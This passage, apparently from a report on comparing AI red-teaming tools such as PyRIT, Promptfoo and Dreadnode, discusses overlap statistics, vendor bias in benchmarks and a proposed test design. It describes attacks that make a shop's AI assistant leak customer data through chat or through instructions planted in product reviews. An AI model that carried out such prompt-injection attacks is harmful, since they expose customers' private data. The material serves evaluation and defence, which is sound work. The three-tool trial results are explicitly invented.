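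The fixed goals probably raised the overlap too. A tool in GreyZone could only succeed or fail at the 46 goals it was given, whereas a static analyser can report anything it detects in thousands of lines of code. Some scenarios may also supply an opening attack message, which would make the tools' first messages more alike. The attacking models, all from the GPT family, may produce similar pretexts, but nobody has rerun GreyZone with different attacking models to see whether the overlap would fall.

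The way GreyZone counts findings also raises the overlap, because two tools share a finding if they succeed in the same scenario, even by different methods. For example, two tools that each obtained a different one of the coding assistant's four credentials would share a finding.

### Luck and the findings that only one tool made

In each of the four scenarios that only one tool covered, that tool succeeded in just one run. PyRIT alone obtained the takeover memo on the workplace platform Clawith, Dreadnode alone succeeded in two scenarios, and Promptfoo alone succeeded in one. These results could easily be due to luck rather than special strengths. If all four tools had the same one-in-twelve chance of success in each run of a scenario, only one tool would succeed in about two thirds of the scenarios where any did. Promptfoo apparently also obtained the memo in a run outside the main test.

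Two other scenarios each had four successes in 12 runs, split evenly between two tools. This is slightly better evidence of a real difference. If all the runs in a scenario were equally likely to succeed, four successes would be confined to two tools about 18% of the time.

Comparing equal numbers of runs is a fairer way to measure what extra tools add. In GreyZone, three runs with one tool covered 15 scenarios for PyRIT, 15 for Dreadnode and 14 for Promptfoo, an average of 14.7. Combining one run from each tool also covered 14.7 scenarios, averaged across all possible combinations. Using the three tools once each was therefore no better on average than running one tool three times.

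A company with one working tool should therefore run it several more times before paying for another, at least when it already knows which goals to test. Setting up a second tool also takes work, such as building an adapter. The result may not hold when tools choose their own goals, because running a tool again won't help with areas it never tests, such as invoices.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

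Researchers can also use overlap to estimate how many flaws nobody has found. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. To estimate how many fish are in a pond, a biologist catches 100, marks them and puts them back. If a quarter of the fish in a later catch have marks, the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of the population, so the pond has about 400 fish.

With two tools, the first tool's findings take the place of the marked fish. If the first tool finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and they share *m*, then the first tool has found a share *m*/*b* of the second tool's flaws. If it has found the same share of all the flaws,

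estimated total = *a* × *b* / *m*.

Suppose one tool finds ten flaws in the shop's assistant, another finds eight, and they share four. The estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The tools have found 14 different flaws, so about six remain. Software engineers have used the same calculation to estimate how many defects were missed by everyone when several people inspect a document or a piece of code separately.

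For PyRIT and Dreadnode, the estimate is 15 × 15 / 13, or about 17 scenarios in which an attack can succeed. That is fewer than the 18 in which the four tools had already succeeded. The table gives the estimate for every pair.

| Tools | Scenarios shared | Covered by either | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT and Dreadnode | 13 | 17 | 17.3 |
| PyRIT and Promptfoo | 13 | 16 | 16.2 |
| Dreadnode and Promptfoo | 12 | 17 | 17.5 |
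| PyRIT and DeepTeam | 12 | 15 | 15.0 |
| Dreadnode and DeepTeam | 12 | 15 | 15.0 |
| Promptfoo and DeepTeam | 12 | 14 | 14.0 |

All six estimates are below 18. A standard formula gives a narrow 95% interval of about 16 to 18 for PyRIT and Dreadnode, but the true total could be anywhere from 18 to 46, because nobody has shown that the 28 scenarios every tool failed are safe.

The estimate is too low because the tools tend to succeed on the same scenarios. Dreadnode covered 13 of the 15 scenarios that PyRIT covered (87%), but only two of the 31 that PyRIT missed (6%). The formula assumes that these two rates would be about equal among scenarios where an attack can succeed. The large overlap therefore leads to a low estimate of how many such scenarios are left, but it may only mean that the same attacks are easy for both tools.

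The Java study provides a check on the method because the total number of bugs, 594, is known. Two pairs of tools found two bugs in common each, and the estimates from those pairs are below 100. The third pair found none in common, so the formula would require dividing by zero. At best, the method estimates how many flaws the tools can find, and most of the 594 bugs were probably ones that none of the three could find.

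### Errors in both directions

Two invented examples show how the estimate can be too low or too high. Each target has 100 flaws. The first has 20 easy flaws and 80 hard ones, and each tool has a 90% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 5% chance of finding any given hard one. The second has 50 flaws in its chat window and 50 in the way it reads documents. Tool A finds 80% of the chat flaws and 10% of the document flaws, and Tool B does the reverse.

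| | Same easy flaws | Opposite strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A's findings | 22 | 45 |
| Tool B's findings | 22 | 45 |
| Shared findings | About 16 | 8 |
| Different flaws found | About 28 | 82 |
| Estimated total | About 30 | About 253 |
| True total | 100 | 100 |

In the first example, the tools seem to have found almost every flaw but missed 72. In the second, they seem to have found only a third of the flaws when they actually found 82%. Testers can't tell from the counts alone which error they face. Planting faults could help, because testers can then see whether the tools tend to find the same ones.

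More elaborate versions of the method allow for some flaws being harder to find than others. One of them, Chao's estimator, uses the number of flaws that only one tool found (*q*₁) and the number that exactly two found (*q*₂). With four tools, it adds ¾ × *q*₁² / (2*q*₂) to the total already found. In GreyZone, *q*₁ was four scenarios and *q*₂ was two, so the estimate is 18 + 3 = 21. Statisticians treat this as a lower bound, because flaws that almost no tool can find don't show up in the counts.

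This estimate is also sensitive to a single run. If Promptfoo had succeeded in the memo scenario during the main test, as it did separately, there would have been three scenarios of each kind. The estimate would then have fallen to about 19, with one undiscovered success instead of three.

False alarms can cause much larger errors. In the earlier example, where each tool reports the same 20 real flaws and 80 false alarms of its own, the formula gives 100 × 100 / 20, or 500 flaws. Splitting one flaw into several findings also inflates the estimate if the tools describe the flaw differently.

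### Matching findings before counting them

Testers therefore need to confirm and match the findings before they can calculate an overlap. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of attacking the open model GPT-OSS-20B, giving each the same number of queries. The paper's own method found 47 vulnerabilities, an automated rival called AdvPrompter found 23, fixed templates found 18, three human experts found 12 and random prompts found five. The paper breaks these totals down by category but doesn't report which findings are the same. The 47 could include everything the other methods found, or the five methods could have found 105 different vulnerabilities. A buyer would need to know how much the findings overlap before deciding whether to keep the experts.

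Raw counts also don't show how broad a search was. When Wei and colleagues removed the rule that made their method cover different categories, it still found 44 vulnerabilities, but in only two categories instead of all six.

A matching rule can also be too loose. Habib and Pradel describe an earlier study that counted a bug as found if any warning fell on a faulty line. By that rule, static analysers found 50% to 95% of the bugs, but one tool flagged up to 57% of all lines. Two tools that each flagged 57% of lines at random would both be credited with finding about a third of all one-line bugs, and so would seem to agree. In Habib and Pradel's own study, one warning fell on the faulty line but concerned a missing label, while the bug was a missing special case in a multiplication. Tomassi and Rubio-González tested five analysers on 102 real bugs involving missing objects. They applied two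 existing methods of deciding whether a tool had found a bug and introduced two more.

For an AI application, it makes sense to match findings by what would fix them. Suppose two tools produce ten confirmed leaks of customer addresses from the shop's assistant. In six, the attacker poses as the customer in the chat window, and in the other four, the instructions are in a product review. The team adds a check that an order belongs to the person asking and repeats all ten attacks several times. If all ten stop working, the leaks probably have one cause. If only the six chat attacks stop, the assistant has at least one other flaw. This test doesn't work as well for flaws in the model itself, since retraining or new instructions may block many unrelated attacks at once.

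The team should choose the matching rule before it sees which tool benefits. It could also report the overlap both by leaked record and by repair, since the difference between the two figures would show how much the result depends on the rule.

### How much a second clean report is worth

Agreement between tools can make a shop more confident that a finding is real, though two tools that use the same judge model may share its false alarms. It is much weaker evidence that the tools have found everything. In the earlier case, half of all shop assistants have a flaw and the tools raise no false alarms. If a tool finds the flaw in 60% of the assistants that have it, an assistant with a clean report still has a 29% chance of being flawed. A clean report from a second, equally good tool lowers this to about 14% if the tools succeed independently, but the chance stays at 29% if the second tool finds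 the flaw only where the first one does.

GreyZone's results suggest that tools with similar attacking models and the same goals are closer to the second case. A team that wants a second search should therefore look for a tool that works differently, even if its success rate is lower, such as one that uses another developer's attacking model or concentrates on planted documents instead of chat. A skilled person could also do the second search. The published comparisons don't show how much any of these would add, because none has let several red-teaming tools choose their own goals on the same application and then checked which confirmed findings matched.

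## Who pays for comparisons and who may publish them

A careful comparison of security tools takes months of skilled work, and the companies that sell the tools have the most reason to pay for it. Such a company can get a result it likes without falsifying anything, by choosing the test cases, the settings of its rivals' tools, the metric or the software versions. It can also withhold an unwelcome result. Makers, buyers and testers of software-security tools have argued publicly about these issues for years, and the same arguments apply to the comparisons that vendors of AI red-teaming tools now publish.

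### The dispute over the OWASP Benchmark

OWASP published its Benchmark, the set of small Java test cases, in August 2015 with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. The next month, Contrast Security issued a press release, *US Department of Homeland Security-funded project documents weak performance of application security* (2015), reporting a Benchmark score of 92% for its own product, which monitors a web application from the inside while it runs. The company reported 33% for the best static analysers and 17% to 18% for the best scanners that attack a website from outside, but did not name any of them. Contrast named the Department in its headline and quoted a Department official, who praised the Benchmark but did not mention Contrast's product.

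Contrast and OWASP already had close ties. OWASP (2015) had welcomed the company as a corporate sponsor in January. Contrast's founder, Jeff Williams, had helped found OWASP and chaired it for eight years, according to *Jeff Williams*, a profile by the security-training company SANS.

Rivals objected within days. Veracode (2015) had interests on both sides, because it sold competing scanners and also resold Contrast's technology. It called the Benchmark a welcome effort at an early stage but had three complaints about how people were using it:

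- **Test conditions.** A tool like Contrast's can judge only the code that runs during the test, and the Benchmark came with a script that filled in every form in the application. Testers of real applications reach less of the code. Veracode suggested multiplying the scores of such tools by a realistic coverage figure, for example 65%.
- **Versions.** Version 1.1 had about 20,000 test cases and the trial release of version 1.2 had about 3,000. Some published comparisons didn't state which version each tool had faced.
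- **Metric.** Veracode wanted the Benchmark to report recall and the false-positive rate separately instead of combining them, because finding a flaw matters more, up to a point, than avoiding a false alarm.

The first complaint makes only a limited difference, because multiplying 92% by 0.65 still gives about 60%, almost twice the best static analyser's score. The other two complaints are harder for outsiders to assess because Contrast's release gave only one figure for each type of product. Pellew and Raza also objected to the metric in 2026, and they too had a product to sell.

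OWASP's board met the project's leaders and the vendor in October. In December, it moved the Benchmark back to "Incubator" status, the level for early projects, until the project had several supporters and was independent of vendors. In its public statement, OWASP (2016) still called the Benchmark useful, but said the board was "not comfortable" with its early use "to promote a vendor tool". The statement doesn't name Contrast or dispute any score, and the board's objection to the promotion would apply even if every number in the press release were correct.

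In a later study by Li and colleagues, a Contrast tool came first on the Benchmark and last on real vulnerabilities. This doesn't settle the 2015 argument, because the tool was one of the company's static analysers, a different kind of product from the one in the press release.

### A sponsored review with disclosed funding

Contrast reported its own scores. A vendor can also pay an outside firm to run the test, as Semgrep did with the security consultancy Doyensec. In *Supply Chain Benchmark*, Carettoni and Trummer compared how well Semgrep, Snyk and Dependabot handle programs that include open-source libraries with known flaws. Such a program may never call the flawed part of the library, and they tested which tools could tell whether it does.

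The report gives the time staff spent checking each tool's alarms and the average time per alarm, 12.3 minutes. The approximate counts in the table are calculated from those figures.

| Tool | Alarms to check | Correct alarms | Share correct | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | 110 | 13 | 12% | 22.6 hours |
| Snyk | 85 | 8 | 9% | 17.4 hours |
| Semgrep | 12 | 10 | 83% | 2.5 hours |

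Carettoni and Trummer concluded that Semgrep was the clear choice for a team that wants few false alarms. They also reported that Dependabot found the most real problems, about three more than Semgrep, but it raised roughly 98 more alarms and took roughly 20 more hours to check. Semgrep raised only about 12 alarms, of which 83% were real, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 95%, though even the low end would be far ahead of the other two tools.

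Semgrep benefited from two choices that the report explains. The first was how the testers selected cases. They ran Semgrep on popular public projects and picked 100 of its findings, half of which it had marked as reachable by the program and half as unreachable. They then ran the other tools on the same projects. This excluded any project where Semgrep had found nothing, however much it had missed there. Carettoni and Trummer called this a compromise and accepted it because they cared mostly about false alarms.

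The second choice was to count an alarm as false if the program didn't use the flawed part of the library. According to its documentation, Dependabot could check for such use in only 79 Python cases, and Snyk could do so only for Java. Elsewhere, both tools mostly matched library names and versions. If the testers had counted every outdated library as a correct finding, as some security teams would want, many of Dependabot's alarms would have counted as correct.

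The funding statement deserves as much attention as the scores. Doyensec says that it had complete freedom over the research and never adjusted a result. But Semgrep had the right to decide whether to publish the whole report or only cite parts of it. A sponsor with that right can leave unfavourable results unpublished without altering them. Suppose a company sells a tool exactly as good as its rival's and commissions four honest reviews, each with an even chance of favouring it. If the company publishes only favourable reviews, it has a 94% chance of getting at least one to show customers. Nothing suggests that Semgrep held back other reviews, but readers have no way to check, here or with most sponsored tests.

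### Licences that forbid publication

Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results without the maker's permission. People call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a database researcher at the University of Wisconsin. He and his colleagues published speed tests in 1983 in which Oracle's database did badly, and Oracle responded by adding a licence term that banned customers from publishing benchmarks. Other database makers followed.

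Makers can defend such clauses by arguing that a careless tester may damage a good product's reputation before anyone spots the mistake. But the clauses also stop careful testers, while makers remain free to publish their own tests. Readers also can't tell whether a product is missing from a comparison for legal reasons or because nobody thought to include it. Some researchers publish a commercial tool's results without naming it, as Lipp and colleagues did with the commercial analyser in their study. This protects the maker but leaves buyers unable to act on the result.

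Anyone may publish results for garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo and DeepTeam, since their open-source licences do not forbid it. This may be one reason they appear so often in published work. Dreadnode is the only commercial platform in the two main comparisons, and Zhou and colleagues reported its results by name. Vendors of other commercial platforms negotiate each contract individually, so a vendor that does not want its platform tested can decline to supply the tester.

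### Why NIST doesn't rank tools

In NIST's Static Analysis Tool Expositions, toolmakers run their own tools on programs that NIST supplies, and NIST's researchers analyse the output. NIST's *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE)* (2021) describes the series as non-competitive. Its purpose is to work out how to assess tools, not to pick the best, because tools have different strengths. Slides from AppSec USA (2011), a security conference, show that a 2010 study by the National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software also declined to choose a winner and numbered its tools instead of naming them.

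In *SATE?*, a message from May 2010, Manico accused NIST of holding back the detailed results of its second exposition under pressure from vendors. He wrote that the data would have shown that false alarms were overwhelming and that manual review was cheaper. He also complained about the choice of findings. All the Java programs in the test had a weakness in how they scrambled passwords and similar data, but the analysis ignored it because no tool could detect it.

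Manico later posted the reply from NIST's Vadim Okun and called it "great". Okun said the delay had no sinister cause. The full data from the first exposition had been public since the previous summer, and the second set was due that month. He admitted that the first analysis had used a non-random selection of warnings and had applied its criteria inconsistently. For the second exposition, NIST had hired security experts to look for weaknesses themselves, which partly answers the complaint about findings that no tool could make.

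The argument continued a year later in the comments on *A Client-Oriented OWASP* (2011), a blog post whose author recalled a speaker at a 2008 conference refusing to show figures for individual tools. A reader who identified himself as Chris Eng of Veracode was fairly sure that NIST had released the full data. He thought the bigger problem was that major vendors had chosen not to take part. Another reader agreed that the data had been released, but said they came as hundreds of megabytes in NIST's own format, which no ordinary customer would read.

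NIST then gave up openness to get more participants. Delaitre's (2013) *Static analysis tool exposition (SATE) V Call for participation* announced that, for the fifth exposition, NIST would not publish a tool's output unless its maker agreed. According to NIST's *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) V*, a maker could also withdraw before the deadline, and NIST would never reveal that the maker had signed up. NIST also planned to give makers a list of the publicly reported vulnerabilities in the test programs. A maker could therefore have compared its results with the list and withdrawn in secret if they were poor. NIST's *SATE VI* reports that the sixth exposition kept the right to withdraw in secret and made all individual results anonymous.

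Makers remained free to publish their own results, and they are most likely to do so when the results are good. The fifth exposition included a special award for analysers that never raise a false alarm, and a single mistake disqualified a tool. TrustInSoft advertises that its technology met the criteria for all five classes of weakness, but by the company's own account it was the only entrant for the award.

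In the sixth exposition, NIST also used a vendor's software to plant faults in one test program. The vendor, GrammaTech, sells an analyser called CodeSonar. NIST disclosed this and said that GrammaTech develops the two products independently. That makes a deliberate advantage for CodeSonar unlikely, but engineers at the same company may still have similar ideas about what a typical bug looks like.

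Anonymous results are enough to show what static analysers as a group tend to miss, and NIST probably got more honest data by keeping the tools anonymous than it would have from a contest. But anonymous results don't help a company choose which product to buy.

### Research groups with nothing to sell

Commercial interests may not be the only reason comparisons favour particular tools. Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014), in *Researcher bias*, combined 600 results from 42 academic studies of defect prediction, which uses machine learning to guess which parts of a program contain bugs. They asked what explained the differences in accuracy. The research group that did the work accounted for 31% of the variation and the data set for 11%. The prediction method, which the studies had set out to compare, accounted for 1.3%.

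Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues objected in 2016 that research groups tend to reuse the same data sets, so a difference between two groups' results may come from their data. When Tantithamthavorn's team looked only at results on data from Eclipse, a programming tool, most of the research-group effect disappeared. Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2017), in *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"*, answered that Eclipse data made up only a fifth of their results, and repeated the analysis on a larger set from NASA.

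| Data | Results | Research groups | Variation explained by group | Variation explained by method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 600 | 23 | 31.0% | 1.3% |
| Eclipse only | 126 | 7 | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| NASA only | 351 | 14 | 21.2% | 4.9% |

The critics were right that the 31% is uncertain. Shepperd and colleagues agree that their calculation assigns any overlap between two factors to whichever comes first, and they had put the research group first. On the Eclipse data, the group matters only slightly more than the method, and the choice of input measurements matters more than both. But the method explains less than 5% of the variation in every row, so it is a poor predictor of a study's result.

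None of this shows that the researchers were dishonest. Shepperd and colleagues suggest that "research group" is a proxy for many things, including expertise and habits of analysis. A group that has spent years on one method may tune it well but run the rival method by following the manual, without tuning it. A vendor has the same problem even when it tries to be fair, and it also has money at stake.

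### Vendors' lists of the best red-teaming tools

A search for AI red-teaming tools soon turns up articles that rank them, often written by companies that sell one. These articles are poor evidence about the tools, but they show clearly how the choice of criteria can decide a ranking. In *5 Best AI Red Teaming Tools to Find AI Security Vulnerabilities*, Ip ranks Confident AI first, and the byline states that he is its co-founder. Synack's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools to Find AI Security Vulnerabilities in 2026* ranks Synack first.

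| | Confident AI's list | Synack's list |
|---|---|---|
| First place | Confident AI | Synack |
| Main reason | Joins red teaming with quality testing and monitoring | People confirm what the software finds |
| Other commercial products | Mindgard, HiddenLayer, Lakera Red | Mindgard, Lakera Red, HiddenLayer, Prompt Security, Protect AI |
| Open-source tools | DeepTeam | PyRIT, garak |
| Test runs described | None | None |

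Synack and Confident AI each win their own comparison on a feature that the company says no other product on its list has. If the two lists swapped criteria, each company would lose its advantage. Neither company appears on the other's list, and neither list includes Promptfoo, despite its wide use.

Ip's company makes both the first tool in his list, Confident AI, and the fifth, DeepTeam. He writes that Confident AI's attacks and the weaknesses it looks for are open to everyone through DeepTeam, and he credits both tools with more than 50 types of weakness and more than 20 types of attack. So the two have much the same attacks, and they differ in the dashboard, the reports and the other services around them. A buyer may well want those services, but can't tell from the ranking which tool finds more flaws.

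Ip says he based the ranking on documentation, code repositories, prices and online discussions, and gave better ratings to vendors that publish their attacks and methods. DeepTeam publishes all of its code and still came last. He also applies his clear-pricing criterion unevenly. He counts custom prices against Mindgard, HiddenLayer and Lakera Red. Confident AI's red teaming has a custom price too, but among its drawbacks he mentions only that the feature requires the most expensive plan.

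Synack supports its case for human testers with a Stanford study from December 2025, in which the best autonomous agent missed a serious flaw that 80% of the human testers found. The result is real, but the study tested attacks on a university's computer network, not on AI applications. Synack also omits that the study's best agent did better overall than nine of the ten human testers, which is relevant to a buyer choosing between people and software.

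Researchers who introduce a new tool often do something similar with a table of features. They usually choose the columns after deciding what to build, so the new tool tends to have the most ticks. A tick also doesn't show how well a feature works. For example, PyRIT would get a tick under "agent testing", although the Cloud Security Alliance found that it doesn't observe which tools an agent uses. Measured results, like those in the AVISE table, are more useful if they come from current versions.

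### Who owns the AI tools and who tests them

OpenAI bought Promptfoo in March 2026, which gave it control of a popular tool for testing its own models and those of its competitors. OpenAI could now influence which attacks the tool runs by default, how strict its judge is and which weaknesses get new tests first. This wouldn't require bad faith, since engineers naturally write tests for the products they know best. But OpenAI has a strong reason to want a tool that finds flaws in its models before release. Promptfoo's open-source edition also lets outsiders read every change, although they can't see which tests the company decided not to write.

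Every major tool seems to come from an organisation with something to gain from its results. Like OpenAI, the companies behind garak, PyRIT and A.I.G develop language models. The owners of the other tools in the table at the start sell security or testing products.

The people who compare the tools are a more mixed group.

| Study | Who did it | Their own product in the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (GreyZone) | A university | No |
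| Brokman and colleagues | Fujitsu | No |
| *When Scanners Lie* | Fujitsu | No |
| *Comparison requires valid measurement* | Microsoft, which makes PyRIT | No, and it ranks no tools |
| Dheekonda and colleagues | Dreadnode | Yes, and no other tool |
| Wei and colleagues | Developers of a new method | Yes, first of five |
| Pellew and Raza (code scanners) | Developers of Kolega.Dev | Yes, first of 15 on their main measure |

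Fujitsu is less neutral than its rows suggest. In December 2024, soon after the study by Brokman and colleagues appeared, the company announced its own vulnerability scanner for language models. Both Fujitsu studies found serious faults in the judges of existing tools, which favors a company with a new scanner. But Brokman and colleagues also concluded that garak had the most effective attacks, which a competitor would have little reason to invent. And *When Scanners Lie* gives enough detail about each category for a critic to see where garak's own judges did better. The studies are still useful, as long as readers know about the scanner.

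GreyZone comes from university researchers, who seem to have the fewest conflicts of interest. A benchmark that every tool passes easily would attract little attention, which could encourage them to write hard scenarios, but they have no obvious reason to prefer PyRIT to DeepTeam.

In the last two rows, the developers' own entry came first on the measure they chose. This happens so often that such a win is weak evidence, even if the test was fair, because few people write a paper about a new tool that lost. A poor result in the developer's own test, or a win in somebody else's, would be much more informative. Dreadnode's platform has now been through both the company's own test and an outside one, GreyZone, where its success rate was far lower. A buyer who had read only the company's paper could not have known how much the choice of task mattered.

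### Whether outsiders misconfigure the tools

Vendors can reasonably reply that they know their tools best, and that an independent tester who sets one up badly will publish wrong results. One commenter on *A Client-Oriented OWASP* worked for a tool maker and said he routinely turned down invitations to take part in benchmarks. He thought virtually all of them were badly run because the testers lacked time or experience. Even Synack, a competitor, notes that the quality of PyRIT's findings depends heavily on how well a team configures it.

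The comparisons of AI tools give this argument some support. PyRIT's low success rates in the 2024 study were partly due to how Brokman and colleagues set it up. Zhou and colleagues used an outdated version of Promptfoo. In FAR.AI's tests, an expert's attacks worked far more often than random combinations of the same building blocks. If skill matters that much, a poorly run test could easily rank two tools in the wrong order.

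The argument also works against vendors' own comparisons. A vendor is an expert on its own product but not on the others, so its engineers will notice at once if their tool isn't working properly but may take a rival's poor result at face value. Shepperd and colleagues describe this as comparing the expert use of one technique with the inexpert use of another. An independent tester may be unskilled with every tool, which is more even, although it still hurts the results of complicated tools like PyRIT more than those of simple ones.

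Expert users don't prevent every mistake either. In NIST's expositions, where the makers ran their own tools, some otherwise excellent analysers missed simple flaws that they were able to find. NIST suspected that the tools had skipped parts of the code, so it asked makers to report which parts their tools had read and planned to calculate recall both for those parts and for the whole program. An outside tester would probably have attributed the same misses to a weak tool.

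NIST allowed makers to submit a default run, a run with custom rules, or both. A custom run shows what the tool can do when the maker's engineers operate it, while a default run is closer to what a new customer will get. If nobody at the online shop will write custom attacks, the default result is the one that matters to the shop, even if the vendor thinks it is unfair.

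## A design for testing red-teaming tools

A fair comparison of red-teaming tools needs targets with known faults, equal conditions for every tool, and a check of the results that doesn't rely on the tools' own judges. Each published comparison lacks at least one of these. The design below includes all three. It assumes that an independent group, such as a university team, is comparing tools for companies like the online shop, whose AI assistants can see customer records.

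### The decision and the threat model

The testers first write down the decision that the results should inform, because that decision determines what they have to measure. Here, a company is choosing which tool to run before each new release of its assistant, so it needs to know how many faults each tool finds, how often the tool raises false alarms and how much work it takes.

The testers then decide on the threat model before they look at any tool. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, illustrates why with a bank that hires a red team to test its building. Lockpicks help the team test the doors but look suspicious on someone trying to talk their way past the staff. The team's equipment limits which weaknesses it can find, so if the bank is mainly worried about other weaknesses, a good result is falsely reassuring. Similarly, a tool that can only type into a chat window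 can't test an attack delivered through product reviews.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* divides a threat model into a definition of success, the range of attackers' possible goals, and the conditions of the attack. In this test, an attack succeeds if the assistant reveals another customer's data or makes an unauthorised payment or refund. The testers draw the goals from incidents companies have reported, so that common attacks count for more. One attacker is a stranger who can send up to 50 chat messages, and the other is a seller who can post up to ten reviews or invoices. Neither can see the assistant's code or instructions.

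A definition of success can be precise and still useless. The same paper gives the hypothetical example of a definition that counts any reply containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable. The testers should therefore show their definition to people who run such assistants before building anything.

### Four sets of targets

The first set contains 160 faults planted in copies of real applications. The testers plant the faults because they can calculate recall only if they know which faults are there. An attacker can exploit 80 of the faults through chat and the other 80 only through a document that the assistant reads. For each fault, the testers keep one working attack secret as proof that the fault is real. They also vary the kind of mistake and the number of steps an attack needs, since a tool can rely on a shortcut if all the faults work the same way.

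The second set contains a sound twin of each faulty application, in which the testers have repaired the planted fault and changed nothing else. The testers use the twins to measure how often a tool raises a false alarm. "Sound" refers only to the planted fault, because nobody can prove that an application has no others. If a tool obtains real data from a twin, the testers record a new flaw instead of a false alarm and remove that twin from the set. The test needs many twins, because a tool that raises no false alarms on 20 twins could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 14%. With 160 twins, that limit falls to about 2%.

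The third set contains 40 stored versions of models and applications that failed in real use or in earlier tests. The design includes them because planted faults may not resemble accidental ones. The testers record when each failure became public, since an attacking model may have been trained on accounts of the older ones.

The fourth set is four live applications whose owners have agreed to the test. These applications have no answer key, so the testers can't use them to measure recall. But the tools choose their own goals here, which gives them a chance to find kinds of flaw that the testers didn't think of.

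### How many scenarios the test needs

Suppose the testers want to distinguish a tool that finds 25% of the planted faults from one that finds 35%. They want an 80% chance of detecting such a gap, known as the power of the test, and they accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. If each tool faced its own random set of scenarios, the number needed per tool would be

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.35 − 0.25)² ≈ 325.

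The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives 329, so the testers should plan for about 330. Smaller gaps need far more scenarios, such as about 1,250 per tool to tell 25% from 30%.

Giving every tool the same scenarios usually reduces the number of scenarios needed, because only those where exactly one tool succeeds affect the comparison. If one tool alone succeeds in 15% of the scenarios and the other alone in 5%, about 155 scenarios are enough to detect the ten-point difference in their success rates. If the tools disagree on 40% of the scenarios instead of 20%, detecting the same difference takes about 310. Testers don't know the rate of disagreement in advance, so they should estimate it in a small pilot.

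These figures assume that the scenarios are independent. But a tool that works badly on one application will probably miss several of its faults, so 40 applications with four faults each provide less information than 160 applications with one each. If the differences between two tools have a correlation of 0.2 within an application, using four faults per application multiplies the number of scenarios needed by 1 + 3 × 0.2, or 1.6, which raises it from 155 to about 250. The worked trial below does not adjust for this correlation.

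### Setting up and running the tools

The testers run each tool on the first three sets of targets twice, once with its default settings and once with settings chosen by its maker. They include the default run because some buyers have nobody to configure the tool. Every maker gets the same number of days to set up its tool, and practises on separate targets so that it can't tune the tool to the ones used in the test. It must also publish its settings so that customers can copy them. The testers then freeze the version, the settings and the attacking model, because a change halfway through would make the early and late results hard to compare.

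Anti-virus testing has well-developed rules for this stage. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) is a non-profit whose members include makers and testers of security products. Its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) addresses "golden samples", versions that a maker builds to do well in tests and never ships to ordinary customers. A maker that formally takes part must disclose any important difference between the tested product and the one it sells, as well as any features that treat test cases differently based on a tester's file or folder names.

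AMTSO forbids makers from changing a product during a test in order to influence the result, but allows ordinary updates. That makes sense for anti-virus software, which needs constant updates to recognise new threats. A red-teaming tool can do without updates for a few weeks, so a complete freeze is fairer. If a tool runs on its maker's servers, the testers can't freeze it themselves, but they can repeat some of the first scenarios at the end and see whether the results have changed.

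Another AMTSO rule helps prevent configuration mistakes. If a product's detection rate drops from 90% to zero from one month to the next, the tester must try to contact the maker before calling the product defective. Formal participants may also check the tester's configuration of their product. A red-teaming test should let every maker do the same, since a broken connection can look exactly like a weak attack.

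Each tool gets the same limits on messages, money and time in each run. The testers record whether it has succeeded after 1, 10 and 50 messages, so that readers with a smaller budget can use the results. Each tool attacks each target three times, because the result of a single run can depend on luck. If a run fails for technical reasons, the testers repeat it. They also publish scores that count the failed runs as misses, since customers will experience those failures.

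Testing three tools on the 360 targets with a fixed goal requires 6,480 runs. At GreyZone's average of just under two minutes per run, this would take about eight days on one machine. Building the targets would take much longer. Assembling 165 real Java vulnerabilities took more than a year of one person's work.

### Checking the findings

The testers use oracles wherever they can, because a tool's own judge may be wrong. The simplest oracle for leaks is a secret that exists nowhere else. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a platform that tests attacking tools against defensive filters. The platform gives the target invented secrets, so that the judge can tell a real leak from data the model made up. In this test, each run would have new customer addresses, so a tool could not score by repeating an address from an earlier run.

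ACEA also records whether each round ended because the filter blocked the message or altered the reply, the target refused by itself, or the attack succeeded. In one 30-round run, a deliberately minimal defence had a perfect defence rate without blocking anything, because the target refused every attack by itself. When the filter blocks an attack, the platform still generates the target's reply but doesn't deliver it. This separates weak attacks from strong ones that only the filter stopped, which a company would want to know about before replacing its filter.

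A planted fault counts as found only if the oracle confirms the violation and the tool reports it. A customer sees only the report, so a leak that the tool causes but doesn't detect is of no use to them. The testers also publish the number of violations the oracle confirmed, whether or not the tool reported them, because a tool with strong attacks and a poor judge may be easy to improve.

In the live applications, some findings will have no oracle. For these, people label a random sample of the replies without knowing which tool produced them, and the testers use the labels to correct the judge's counts. The testers treat findings as the same if one repair would stop them all, following a rule written beforehand.

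### A worked trial with three tools

The tools Alder, Birch and Cedar are invented, as are all their results.

| Tool and settings | Chat faults found (of 80) | Document faults found (of 80) | Sound twins wrongly flagged (of 160) | Past failures found (of 40) | Set-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, default | 48 | 8 | 5 | 16 | 2 hours |
| Alder, maker's | 50 | 10 | 6 | 17 | 6 hours |
| Birch, default | 32 | 8 | 24 | 11 | 5 hours |
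| Birch, maker's | 56 | 32 | 40 | 23 | 60 hours |
| Cedar, default | 12 | 28 | 8 | 9 | 4 hours |
| Cedar, maker's | 12 | 40 | 8 | 13 | 15 hours |

At default settings, Alder finds 56 of the 160 planted faults (35%), while Birch and Cedar find 40 each (25%). Alder finds 24 faults that Birch misses, and Birch finds eight that Alder misses. The 95% interval for Alder's lead over Birch is about 3 to 17 points, so the lead is probably real.

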